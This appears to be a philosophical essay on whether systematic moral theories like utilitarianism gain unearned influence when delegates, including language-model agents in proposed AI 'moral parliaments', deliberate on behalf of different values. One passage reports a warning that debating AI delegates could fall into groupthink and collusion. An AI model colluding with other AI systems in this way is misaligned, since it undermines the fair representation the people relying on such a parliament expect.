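# Do systematic moral theories have an unfair advantage when representatives of different values deliberate?

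## The worry and the setting in which it arises

People who disagree about morality often have to make a decision together, and a single person can face a similar problem when unsure which moral view is right. One proposed solution is to appoint delegates, each of whom speaks for one moral outlook and may be a person, an AI agent or an imagined party. The delegates argue, make deals and vote until they reach a decision. The worry is that this procedure unfairly favours some outlooks because their case is easy to put into words.

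*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023), which presents a design for groups of language models that represent moral theories, uses the example of twenty people on a desert island with too little food. Its delegate for duties answers that everyone has an equal right to food and so should get an equal share. Its utilitarian delegate would match each portion to what the person can do for the group's survival. Suppose the third delegate represents ordinary common-sense morality, and the utilitarian has calculated that extra rations for the six best fishers should leave seventeen people alive when a ship arrives, against fourteen on equal shares. The delegate for duties has no such number, but does have a rule and can say exactly how the plan breaks it. The common-sense delegate thinks both have missed something. The oldest castaway gave away her own water on the first night,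 and one of the fishers would eat a double portion beside his hungry brother. The delegate thinks these considerations probably don't outweigh three lives but might outweigh one, and cannot say where the line falls. It can tell the others only that they are about to lose something important.

The other delegates will ask the common-sense delegate for a figure or a principle, get neither, and move on. This is a worry because they would do so even if the common-sense delegate were right.

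A systematic theory is a moral view that derives its verdicts from one or a few explicit principles. The standard example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Parts of deontology, the family of views on which some acts are obligatory or forbidden whatever their results, also come close to being systematic, above all Kantian ethics. A pluralist view has several basic considerations, such as gratitude, fairness, loyalty and the relief of suffering, but no master rule, so whoever holds it must weigh them by judgment. The common-sense delegate on the island is a pluralist. Articulability is how far someone can put the grounds of a moral view into explicit reasons that others can check. It concerns grounds more than verdicts, since it is easy to say "Feed the brother too" but hard to explain why brotherhood should decide this case and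 not the next one.

### The moral parliament

The best-known scheme of this kind is the moral parliament. Bostrom (2009) sketched it in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about work with Toby Ord, and called it a metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The scheme is for a person with moral uncertainty, who is unsure which moral view is correct, rather than unsure about facts. The person has some credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, in each of several views. Each view holds seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to that credence, the delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has credence 0.4 that only human welfare counts, 0.3 that the welfare of vertebrates counts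 as well, 0.1 that the welfare of all animals does, and 0.2 that eating pork is always wrong. Of a hundred delegates, forty favour the pie and sixty firmly oppose it, while ten firmly oppose the clams. Hardly any delegates mind the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win, although few would rank it first. Fixing the seats by credence also guards against fanaticism, in which a view with very low credence dominates a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

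The same device appeals to people who think about AI, because an AI that serves many people faces a larger version of Kira's problem. It has to make one decision for several value systems, with no agreed scale for comparing them. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an AI that simulates a parliament with 40% of the seats for utilitarianism, 30% for Kantian ethics and 30% for virtue ethics (which looks to what a person of good character would do), so that no single value system controls it. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives a political reason for looking in this direction, arguing that the main task is to find principles for AI that people widely consider fair, and that nobody needs to identify the true moral theory first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal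 that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had considered all the arguments. It cites Bostrom's model to explain how a small group that cares intensely about one issue, such as cruelty to animals, could prevail on that issue.

The seats measure different things in the two uses, which affects what would count as an unfair advantage. Kira's seats stand for how likely she thinks each view is to be true, so a good argument ought to change them. If the seats instead stand for how many people hold each view, those people have a claim to influence even if their delegate debates badly. A pluralist public that lost influence because its delegate argued poorly would have a complaint, even if its values were mistaken.

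How serious the worry is also depends on whether the delegates deliberate or bargain before they vote. Deliberating delegates exchange reasons, which may change what they believe or value, whereas bargaining delegates exchange concessions while their values stay fixed. Delegates in the original parliament mainly bargain. Bostrom's trade support across issues, and Newberry and Ord's can also propose new compromise options, though Newberry and Ord hope for dialogue between theories as well. The AI versions rely more on argument. Ouwerx and colleagues describe delegates that debate and then vote, and Yudkowsky's proposal defines what people would want partly by what they would want after hearing more arguments. The worry is most serious for deliberation. In pure bargaining, a delegate who cannot explain why gratitude matters can still obtain a concession to it, provided the delegate knows what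 to give up in return. Pluralists may find that difficult to know, because they are often unsure how much of one value they would give up for another, but convincing a utilitarian would be harder.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the worry runs as follows.

1. Moral views differ in articulability.
2. In deliberation, influence follows the strength of explicit argument.
3. Articulability is a poor guide to correctness.
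4. So deliberation shifts decisions towards articulable views, beyond what their plausibility warrants.

The surplus influence in step 4 is an argumentative advantage, meaning influence that a view gains in discussion because it is easy to argue for, beyond what its plausibility warrants.

The evidence for step 1 comes mostly from what philosophers appeal to when they defend a view. *Introduction: Moral Methodology & Reflective Equilibrium*, which opens an online textbook's case for utilitarianism, says that the arguments in its favour "rest overwhelmingly on general theoretical considerations", and that the main advantage of deontological theories is a closer fit with our intuitions about particular cases. It even suggests that readers who like systematic theorising are more likely to be drawn to utilitarianism. This supports step 1, but an intuition about a case can also serve as an argument.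 A critic can describe a situation in which the theory recommends something horrible and let the audience react. Many of the most pressing objections to utilitarianism take that form, as the textbook acknowledges. So pluralists can attack utilitarianism quite articulately, but they have more trouble making a positive case when someone asks why one consideration outweighs another and by how much.

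Whether influence follows argument (step 2) is an empirical question. The relevant evidence is how people's verdicts change when they have to give reasons, how groups' decisions differ from those of their members, and the records of real deliberative bodies. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse*, on the work of ethics commissions, supports step 2 as an ideal. It holds that votes do not settle whether a policy is just, and that in some sense only the quality of the arguments can. In a commission that lived up to this, influence would follow argument by design. But ordinary people may respond less to argument. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a study of how chatbots with built-in moral leanings affect their users, points to earlier research in which reasoned persuasion without emotional resonance often failed to change moral positions, because intuition and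 feeling weigh so heavily in moral judgment. If the other castaways' delegates respond the same way, the story of the hungry brother might persuade them more than the arithmetic does.

Another problem in testing step 2 is that a group can move towards a view for reasons unrelated to the arguments for it. Psychologists have found a utilitarian shift in human groups, in which people reach more outcome-maximising verdicts when they judge a dilemma together than when they judge it alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports a similar shift among language models, with causes that seem mostly different from the human ones. The worry predicts a result like this, but the result supports step 2 only if the arguments caused the shift. Relief at sharing responsibility for a grim choice, for instance, could have the same effect.

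No experiment can settle step 3 directly, because nobody has an independent list of the correct moral views to check against. The closest evidence comes from fields where one can tell, at least roughly, who got it right. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* argues that experts often have reasons outsiders cannot follow, and that a duty to justify themselves to the public pushes experts to act only in ways they can publicly defend. One example is Charity Navigator, an organisation that for much of its existence rated charities chiefly by how little they spent on overhead. Charities that competed for better ratings cut their internal spending past the point where they could work well. A reason that looked sensible on quick inspection, and that anyone could state and check, displaced the better judgment of people who knew the work.

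Nguyen writes about expertise and public oversight, so applying this work to moral theories is an inference. Nguyen also insists that the demand for explicit reasons exposes corruption and bias, and a utilitarian can say the same about demanding reasons for moral intuitions. A feeling that nobody can defend may be wisdom or prejudice, and plenty of past prejudices felt like wisdom to the people who had them. The utilitarian textbook argues similarly that intuitions may lose their force if no independently plausible principle supports them, but it also admits that there is no neutral way to settle a conflict between a principle and an intuition. This makes step 3 the most philosophical part of the argument and probably the hardest to resolve.

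Even if all three premises hold, step 4 needs a benchmark, since "beyond what their plausibility warrants" means little without some idea of what is warranted. In a moral parliament, the seats provide a starting point. If utilitarians enter with 30 seats and leave with 60 votes, either the other delegates learned something or the utilitarians argued better, and the tally is the same in both cases. To tell these apart, one would want to keep the moral view fixed and vary only how well its delegate can argue. The argument also doesn't establish how large the unfair advantage is. "Poor guide" is weaker than "no guide", so some of the movement towards articulable views may be deserved, and if explicit argument changes few votes in practice, the undeserved part could be too small to matter.

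### Two versions of the claim

This worry can mean two different things. One is that utilitarianism wins, because a delegate who can produce numbers can answer every question and compare anything with anything else. The other is that whatever someone has codified wins, including a Kantian test, a statute or a professional code of conduct. Kira's delegates against pork illustrate the second version. They calculate nothing, but their position fits in one sentence, and anyone at the table can check whether she has complied.

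Philosophical critics of moral theory tend to target systematic theories in general, Kantian as well as utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) reports that Williams, a leading British moral philosopher, rejected the codification of ethics that Kantians and (above all) utilitarians think essential, because he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. The encyclopedia's article on *Moral Reasoning* describes a similar division, in which utilitarianism and Kantianism compete with each other and both compete with "anti-theorists", who recognise only particular moral truths. This division puts the island's delegate for duties on the same side as the utilitarian and leaves the pluralist alone on the other.

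The claim that deliberation favours utilitarianism and the claim that it favours codified theories call for different evidence. If a group deciding whether to kill one person to save five moves towards killing, that supports the claim about utilitarianism. It tells us little about codification, since "never kill an innocent person" is as explicit as "save the most lives", unless one adds that appeals to numbers generally prevail over rules. A hospital committee that gives up case-by-case judgment for a written protocol is evidence about codification, but it bears on utilitarianism only if the protocol aims at the best total outcome. A jury that talked itself into applying a strict rule, against the result that would help the most people, would be a counterexample to the claim about utilitarianism and would support the claim about codification.

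### Who has raised it

None of these writers puts the four steps together, and so far the worry has appeared only in parts. The plainest statement of the utilitarian version is a comment on an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. The commenter had read about the shift in human groups and worried that group judgment might lean utilitarian just because a group makes it, not because groups reason better about morality. The commenter was not hostile to utilitarianism, and said that utilitarians were the largest party in their own moral parliament.

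Dale and Saad (2024) raise a related worry in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. They sketch a parliament of AI systems whose members might be a utilitarian, a deontologist and a proponent of common-sense morality, nearly the same group as in the island example. They warn that letting the members debate before voting could lead to groupthink and collusion and could give particular members undue influence. One safeguard they suggest is to have members reason and vote independently. They do not say which member would gain the influence, so the idea that it would be the one with the tidiest theory extends their point.

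The worry does not come from the inventors of the moral parliament. Newberry and Ord raise different objections to their own proposal: the parliament's verdicts can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and political theorists have no agreed best design for a parliament to borrow. Their example does suggest, though, that how easily a view can be put into words may affect whether it gets a seat at all. Three of the four views in Kira's parliament are forms of utilitarianism, and the fourth is a single prohibition. Hendrycks seats virtue ethics alongside the two big systematic traditions, as do Ouwerx and colleagues, but of these designs only Dale and Saad's has a place for common sense as such. When readers of Bostrom's post later tried to formalise the model online, one who had little confidence in any explicitly formulated moral theory asked whether some seats could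 go to gut intuition, but noted the difficulty of not knowing in advance how those delegates would vote.

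## The philosophical case: why systematic theories argue well, and whether that counts in their favour

Very few people are utilitarians, but Scanlon (2003), in *Contractualism and utilitarianism*, writes that many find themselves "pressed" towards utilitarianism when they try to explain their moral beliefs, and that anyone doing moral philosophy has to struggle to avoid it. Scanlon attributes this to fairly sophisticated philosophical considerations, especially doubts about the foundations of rival views. These considerations pull people away from what they believe about right and wrong in ordinary cases.

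The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar diagnosis in the preface to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Critics of utilitarianism had shown where its principle was obscure and where its implications clashed with moral feeling. But they had failed "to construct a workable and systematic moral conception to oppose it" (quoted in the review *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, 1974). Rawls thought this left readers to choose between utilitarianism and an unsystematic appeal to intuition, and that most would settle for utilitarianism with some ad hoc restrictions. He responded by building his own system. One of utilitarianism's most influential opponents thus accepted that defeating a systematic theory requires another one. Whether he was right to accept this depends on what a system contributes to an argument, and on whether that contribution has anything to do with truth.

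### What a system contributes to an argument

A utilitarian can start from premises that sound too modest to dispute. In *The Methods of Ethics*, a Victorian defence of utilitarianism, Sidgwick reasons that if his own happiness is desirable, anyone else's equal happiness must be equally desirable. If we also accept that more of a desirable thing is better than less, and that the right act is the one with the best results, it follows that people ought to produce as much happiness as they can. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which premise is false, and each sounds, on its own, like something a decent person would accept. A pluralist should reject the premise about right acts, because it already rules out the possibility that a promise could make some other act right, but she has to notice this while the argument is being made.

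The method also gives a verdict on every new case, at least in principle. As Sidgwick explains, one compares all the foreseeable pleasures and pains of each option and chooses the one likely to lead to the greatest happiness on the whole. Suppose a company wants to modify goats genetically so that their milk contains a medicine. The utilitarian knows at once to ask how much the goats would suffer, how many patients would benefit, and what those patients would take otherwise. The utilitarian may have to guess at the answers, but the questions are factual. A delegate for common sense has no tradition to consult about such goats and may not have a view yet. Kantians can get stuck as well. DeGrazia (2023), in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm*, asks whether an emergency department should prioritise the patients who arrived first, those in greatest need or those most likely to benefit, and finds that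 the command to treat people as ends in themselves is too abstract to decide.

A theory that can put numbers on a choice also has an advantage in argument. Sidgwick insisted that people need to know not only whether to pursue truth or beauty, but how far to pursue either when the pursuit causes pain, and that this requires a common standard. Suppose a hospital has one donor heart. Patient A has a 50% chance of living another twenty years with it, and patient B has a 90% chance of living another twelve. The utilitarian delegate, using years of life as a rough measure of well-being, multiplies and gets 10 for A and 10.8 for B. Someone objects that A has waited a year longer. The utilitarian asks how many years of life a year of waiting is worth, since anything above 0.8 would change the decision. The objector may be right that the waiting matters, but she has no figure, and everyone can see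 that 10.8 is more than 10. Even crude figures are easier to defend than none, though this comparison is less exact than it looks, because the 90% is an estimate and years are a crude measure of how well a life goes.

Systematic thinkers are also well placed to catch their rivals in inconsistencies. Sidgwick set four tests for a principle that claims to be self-evident. Its terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with other such principles, and people of equally good judgment must not deny it. He then applied these tests to the maxims of common-sense morality. Nearly everyone agrees that people should be grateful, but Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, recounts Sidgwick's difficulty in saying whether the strength of the duty depends on the size of the benefit or on the effort the giver made.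 People also agree about keeping promises, until someone asks about a promise to a person who has since died and cannot release them from it. If a pluralist leaves her maxim vague, it fails the test of clarity, but making it precise requires so many qualifications that it stops seeming self-evident and other people stop agreeing with it. A view with seven principles also has twenty-one pairs that might conflict, and a critic can work through them all. Utilitarians have only one principle, so it can conflict with what people believe but not with another of their own principles.

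Sidgwick was perhaps most persuasive when he agreed with his opponents. He argued that common morality is already utilitarian, though people don't realise it. He observed that people expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat than from most other people, and that both differences match what would be useful. He also noted that people seem to honour knowledge roughly in proportion to the good it produces, and that both sides in the dispute over vivisection argued mostly about benefits and harms. A utilitarian delegate can use the same technique. If the common-sense delegate objects that a plan would betray old friends, he can reply that friendship is a great source of happiness, that betrayal destroys trust, and that his calculation already includes both. He has then accepted her objection, but he counts loyalty only for the happiness it produces.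 To press the objection further, she would have to say that loyalty counts for more than that, which is the part of her view that she finds hardest to defend.

Hurka thinks Sidgwick overused this move. Sidgwick often observed that ordinary people take some account of consequences and immediately concluded that they consider nothing else. For example, he treated the duty to compensate people one has harmed as following simply from benevolence, because compensation undoes a loss of happiness. But a driver who has broken a cyclist's arm has a reason to help that cyclist in particular, even if the same money would do a stranger just as much good. Sidgwick's restatement keeps the part of the concern that can be measured in happiness and omits the rest without acknowledgement.

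Only utilitarians have all of these advantages. Kantians can derive duties from one principle and accuse opponents of contradicting themselves, but they have no numbers and reach no verdict in the emergency department. A lawyer arguing from a statute can usually reach a verdict but doesn't derive it from a deeper principle. If these features create an argumentative advantage, it should be largest for utilitarianism and smaller for other codified views. This is an inference from the list, and none of these philosophers ranks the theories this way.

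### How Sidgwick's argument fared

Sidgwick's case against common-sense morality was very well received by his contemporaries. In 1902 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall reported a general consensus that ethics must be about producing good results. He thought Sidgwick had examined the ordinary rules of conduct so thoroughly that nobody need do it again in detail. Another contemporary, F. H. Hayward, wrote that even pointing out the merits of Sidgwick's chapters on these rules would be "to gild refined gold". Hurka quotes both men and argues that the critique they admired was unpersuasive and unfair.

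Hurka thinks the main trouble is that Sidgwick lacked a concept W. D. Ross introduced later, the prima facie duty, which is a duty that holds other things equal but that a stronger duty can outweigh. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend and on the way you come across the victims of an accident. You have a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help, but helping is more important. The promise still counts for something, which is why you should feel some compunction and may owe your friend something to make up for breaking it. Sidgwick held that a collision between two rules is absolute proof that at least one of them needs qualification. But these two duties don't contradict each other, any more than two forces do when they pull an object in different directions. So common-sense moralists didn't need many of the exceptions he demanded of them. His complaint that they couldn't say exactly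 how much each duty weighs is fair, but this imprecision doesn't make their view inconsistent.

Hurka also complains that Sidgwick barely discussed the principle that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them, which many philosophers now regard as the core of deontology. He adds that Sidgwick's own axioms rely on the same ambiguity he criticised in everyone else's principles. One axiom could mean that, other things equal, people ought to promote the good of others as well as their own. Nearly everyone can accept this, but it is too weak to support utilitarianism because it leaves room for other duties. If it instead means that nothing else could ever count against promoting the good, it does yield utilitarianism, but few people find it obvious.

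This episode is useful because it is one of the few in which philosophers have some agreement about what was wrong with an argument that had convinced able people. It fits the idea that explicit argument brings influence and can also mislead. Still, it's a single episode, Hurka is one critic, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The consensus of 1902 may also have owed something to causes outside philosophy, such as the appeal of social reform. The correction also came from explicit argument, since Ross's concept is as explicit as anything in Sidgwick, and it made pluralism much easier to defend. But Sidgwick's book first appeared in 1874 and Ross's in 1930, so delegates who had an afternoon to decide would have voted with Rashdall before that correction was available.

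Utilitarians have also had more practice at arguing than most. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Rawls on Economists and Philosophers* (2012) quotes a lecture in which Rawls calls the utilitarian tradition "perhaps unique in its collective brilliance", with nearly three centuries of gifted writers who learned from one another. They may have been drawn to the theory because it is true, but its clean premises and calculable results also give clever people more to work on. If that attracted them, part of the theory's stock of good arguments reflects the labour put into it. A delegate who draws on that stock, as any AI model trained on philosophical writing would, starts with more prepared replies than a delegate for gratitude or loyalty.

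### Why pluralists cannot say more

Some pluralists think their difficulty in argument comes from the subject itself. Of these, Ross gives a delegate the most to say. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* lists Ross's seven duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). Ross thought reflection could show each of these to be self-evident. But he held that when duties conflict, nobody can deduce which one wins from the list or from fixed weights, and people have to use judgment. In one of his examples, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thought it plain that one should keep the promise. He also thought that a large enough gain would justify breaking it, but he didn't say how large. The common-sense delegate on the island was in the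 same position.

John McDowell went further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that no set of rules, however subtle, could capture what a morally mature person knows, because sooner or later there would be a case where applying them mechanically struck that person as wrong. He supported this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following rules. Even someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6 relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and a further rule for applying the first would raise the same question of how to apply it. If that holds for arithmetic, he thought, we shouldn't be surprised that someone can reliably recognise kindness without being able to write down a formula for it.

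Jonathan Dancy's particularism is more radical still, because he denies that a consideration must always count the same way. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if you learn that they stole it from the library. The pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure a crowd takes in an execution arguably makes the execution worse. If Dancy is right, even Ross's list is too general, because a promise may sometimes have no weight. A particularist delegate could describe the case at hand in detail and try to get the others to see it her way, but she could never tell them what she would say about the next case.

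These philosophers argue clearly that part of moral knowledge can't be put into words. Their arguments would help the common-sense delegate explain why she has no formula, but they wouldn't help her convince anyone that the hungry brother should have the larger share. Her lack of a formula also shouldn't be excused too easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral reasoning grants that people often see what to do without reasoning, but it adds that moral perception is a shaky guide to novel questions, such as whether courts should enforce surrogacy contracts. The article also argues that claiming a special faculty that simply delivers the answer whenever considerations conflict would cut the inquiry short. It is just as doubtful that anyone will produce a theory from which people can confidently deduce the answer to every concrete case.

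Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), attacked Sidgwick's demand for a common standard. He saw no basis for the common assumption that we can rationally weigh two considerations only by comparing them in terms of a third. A town council deciding whether a handsome bridge is worth the extra money can sensibly weigh beauty against cost without converting either into the other. Williams also thought that modern people had too few ethical ideas and should look after the ones they had, whereas theorists suspect that we have too many and that some are prejudices. On his view, adopting a theory that kept the idea of happiness but dropped those of treachery, gratitude and shame would be a loss, however well its defenders argued.

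Williams also suggested that the demand for a theory comes from modern institutions, which expect officials to base each decision on grounds they can state to the public. In his account, people have come to treat this as the model for all rational thought, including their own private deliberation. In the introduction to their collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), Amartya Sen and Williams separate utilitarianism as a theory of personal morality from utilitarianism as a criterion for public policy, and ask whether anyone needs a theory of such wide scope. The distinction is awkward for pluralists here, because delegates are closer to officials than to private persons. They decide for others, and so owe them reasons that people don't owe for private choices such as a birthday present. Williams's best point against systematic theory is therefore weaker where delegates have to answer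 to the people they represent.

### Whether explicit argument deserves its influence

Delegates who argue well may deserve the influence they gain. J. J. C. Smart, defending utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), observes that ordinary ethical thinking is often muddled or mixed up with dubious metaphysics, and that some ethical systems may look less attractive once philosophers have analysed them clearly. If he is right, a delegate may be unable to explain her view because the view is incoherent.

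Peter Singer supports this suspicion with an account of where our moral judgments come from. In a 1974 article on Sidgwick, he argued that our judgments about particular cases probably derive from discarded religious systems, warped attitudes to sex, and customs that once helped some group to survive. On his view, a theory that fits such judgments well only reproduces their faults. He suggested setting them aside and starting from axioms as close to self-evident as we can find. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) he applied this to the trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it kills one, but would refuse to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer proposed that the refusal reflects an evolved aversion to violence at close quarters, and asked why it should matter whether a way of killing was possible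 a million years ago or became possible only recently.

Joshua Greene, the psychologist and philosopher whose brain-imaging work Singer drew on, compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional responses that come from evolution, culture and personal experience, and they work well for the kinds of problem that shaped them. For unfamiliar problems, and for disputes between groups whose automatic settings differ, Greene recommends the manual mode, which he associates with reasoning about consequences. A parliament of delegates is much like such a dispute, since its members are there because their intuitions disagree. If Greene is right, the common-sense delegate is relying on her feelings in the kind of situation where they are least reliable.

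Greene's argument also counts against some articulate theories. He holds that much Kantian philosophy rationalises emotional reactions, trying to find principles for verdicts that people reached in other ways. If he is right, gifted philosophers spent two centuries giving explicit, checkable reasons for conclusions that had little to do with those reasons. That would strongly support the claim that articulability is a poor guide to correctness. But it would be odd for a utilitarian to welcome this result, because the argument doesn't rule out that utilitarians have done the same.

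Selim Berker replied in 2009 that such arguments depend little on the neuroscience. Dismissing the footbridge verdict requires assuming that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, and that assumption is a general intuition, not a finding from brain scans. Singer's axioms are intuitions too. Skelton's *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (2010) describes a disagreement between Rawls and Singer about how Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism. Rawls reads him as justifying it by its fit with common-sense morality, while Singer thinks he relied on intuitions about first principles. On Singer's reading, even the most systematic utilitarian starts from claims that simply seem true. Both sides therefore need some intuitions, and they disagree about which to trust.

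In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Michael Huemer argues that people should discount intuitions that biology, culture, strong emotion or self-interest is likely to have distorted. This removes a good deal of common-sense morality. Abstract principles are less exposed to these influences, but Huemer thinks people accept them by overgeneralising from typical cases. He has most confidence in formal intuitions, such as the principle that "better than" is transitive, so an option that is better than a second one must also be better than anything the second one surpasses. His argument helps utilitarianism less than it might seem to, because "the right act is the one with the best results" is the sort of principle someone might accept after thinking only of typical cases, and many other views respect the formal principles equally well.

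Defenders of intuition reply that moral theories have to be tested against something. For Ross, "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people" are to ethics what sense perceptions are to natural science. Bedke explains that many philosophers now develop this idea by treating an intuition as a state in which something seems true, as it seems to you that an apple is green or that you locked the car. They hold that such a state is fallible but gives some support to what seems true. A stick in water looks bent, but we correct for that and still trust our eyesight. On this view, the common-sense delegate who says the plan seems wrong has offered evidence, even if she can't say why.

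Other people may not treat a delegate's sense that something is wrong as evidence. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, argues against many philosophers that ethicists never really offer the fact that something is intuitive as a reason to believe it. According to Herok, they use claims that happen to be intuitive as premises, and they use intuitions to clarify or persuade. Herok also stresses that philosophy is a public activity and that private grounds for a belief don't count as philosophical evidence until someone appeals to them in public. If that is how philosophers proceed, the delegate's sense that something is wrong carries no weight among them until she turns it into a premise. Herok's argument describes what philosophers do and leaves open whether they should do it.

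The case for simplicity also depends on how reliable moral intuition is. Suppose you have plotted ten measurements and they lie near a straight line, with several clearly off it. If the instrument is poor, the line is probably closer to the truth than a wiggly curve through all ten points. If the instrument is good, the points off the line are evidence that the relationship isn't straight. Singer thinks moral intuition is a poor instrument and Ross thinks it is a fairly good one, so each gives simplicity a weight that makes sense given his view. A reviewer of Rawls in The New York Review of Books took the moderate position that in this field instructive generalities always fit somewhat loosely in peripheral cases. That seems right, but the cases that utilitarianism fits badly are not all peripheral. Scanlon describes the implications of its simplest form as "wildly at variance with firmly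 held moral convictions". Someone who accepts those implications for the sake of simplicity needs a good reason to think that our intuitions are unreliable in the particular cases where they conflict with the theory.

Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, discusses the suggestion that intuition does better than explicit, rule-guided thinking when a choice involves many considerations, because explicit thinking can handle only a few at once. The evidence came from experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues. In one of them, people read twelve facts about each of four flats, one of which was clearly the best. Those whom the experimenters then distracted for a while preferred that flat to the worst one, while those who thought it over carefully did not. The finding has not held up well, and a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015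 found no advantage for distraction. Musschenga had already given a separate reason why the finding couldn't settle whether intuition does better on moral questions, which is that such a test requires agreement on what makes a choice good. Everyone agrees on what makes a flat desirable, and one could run a similar test on doctors allocating a heart if they agreed that it should go to the patient who needs it most. But there are no agreed criteria for questions such as the genetic modification of animals, so nobody can check whether the intuitive judgment or the reasoned one was better.

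Step 3 of the argument is therefore stronger than its critics might like, though it needs careful wording. Singer, Greene and Huemer give good reasons to distrust many intuitions. But they defend the reliability of certain starting points, which is different from how easily people can put a view into words. For example, "count every person's happiness equally" and "obey your father" are both easy to state.

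### Easier to state and easier to refute

A clear theory is easier to criticise because critics can work out what it implies. The best-known example is from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose one world has ten billion people with a high quality of life, say 100 units of well-being each, and another has two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each. The totals are one trillion and two trillion, so anyone who thinks that more total well-being is always better must prefer the second world. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many people who hear it immediately reject the theory. Some utilitarians amend the theory. Others argue that we should accept the conclusion, as does Huemer, though he isn't defending utilitarianism as such. A pluralist avoids this objection because she never claimed that well-being adds up in this way without limit.

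Systematic theories are easy to refute, which should cancel some of the advantage they get from being easy to state. This probably matters less in a committee than in a seminar. Philosophers may spend an afternoon on a thought experiment about a world of two trillion people, but delegates dividing a health budget will regard it as a distraction. A counterexample also lowers confidence in the theory without giving the group another way to decide. Rawls made this complaint about utilitarianism's critics, and a utilitarian delegate can make it too, by conceding the odd case and asking how the others propose to divide the budget.

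DeGrazia raises a more serious difficulty for the idea that systematic theories argue best. He claims that the most powerful ethical arguments rarely appeal to a theory. They start from what he calls a sturdy norm, a principle or judgment that the audience already holds with confidence, and add a new idea or fact that leads to a surprising result. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in her defence of abortion, asks readers to imagine waking up in a hospital where their kidneys are keeping a famous violinist alive for nine months. Most feel that they may disconnect themselves, and Thomson argues that many pregnancies are similar in the respects that matter. Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein started from two goals that nearly everyone shared, covering everybody and controlling costs, and used American and Canadian data to argue for universal health care in the United States. Only one of DeGrazia's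 five examples involves a moral theory, Tom Regan's theory of animal rights, and Regan builds it from judgments about cases.

DeGrazia's reason is practical. Listeners rarely share the speaker's theory, and trying to prove it to them would take a long time and probably fail. If this is right, step 1 exaggerates the difference in how easily views can be articulated, at least on single issues where the audience shares a firm conviction.

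This evidence has limits. DeGrazia chose articles that he found powerful, all by skilled writers who had months to find the right example. Each article addresses a single question, while delegates may have to settle a long series of questions and explain why they treated one case differently from another. One of the five articles is also Singer's famous argument about famine. Singer is a utilitarian, but his argument uses only the premise that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of moral importance, we should. Readers who would never accept utilitarianism accept this premise. Utilitarianism may well have helped Singer find the argument, though, because a utilitarian knows in advance which conclusions he is looking for and can search common sense for premises that support them. A delegate with a systematic theory can therefore benefit from it even in a debate where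 nobody mentions theories.

### How far an argument should move a listener

On a standard definition of evidence that Herok quotes from Nevin Climenhaga, a good argument from such a delegate is evidence for the delegate's theory if the theory is more probable given the argument than without it. How much the argument should raise a listener's credence depends on how likely it would have been if the theory were false. The figures in the following illustration are invented.

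A listener starts with credence 0.3 in the systematic view. Its delegates are resourceful. If the view is true, they will produce an argument that she finds compelling with probability 0.9, and if it is false they will still manage this with probability 0.8. They produce one. By Bayes' rule, her credence should now be

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

It has hardly moved, because she was very likely to hear a compelling argument whatever the truth was. Now suppose she overlooks how resourceful the delegates are, and thinks that they could have argued so well for a false view only with probability 0.3. Her calculation becomes

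0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

She has gone from doubting the view to thinking it more likely true than not. The difference between 0.33 and 0.56 is an argumentative advantage in the strict sense. The error grows as she hears more arguments. If we treat the arguments as independent for simplicity, then after four compelling ones the careful listener should be at about 0.41 and the careless one will be at about 0.97. Even 0.41 is too high, because arguments from one tradition tend to share premises.

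The listener should therefore discount an argument by how easily the delegates would have produced it whether or not their view was true. The same reasoning applies to a delegate who is bad at arguing. Suppose the listener also has credence 0.3 in a pluralist view whose delegate would produce a compelling argument with probability 0.2 if the view were true and 0.1 if it were false. If the delegate says nothing persuasive, her credence in the view should fall only to about 0.28, because silence was likely either way. If he does produce a compelling argument, it should rise to about 0.46. She should therefore give more weight to a good argument from a delegate who rarely produces one than to another from a delegate who always can.

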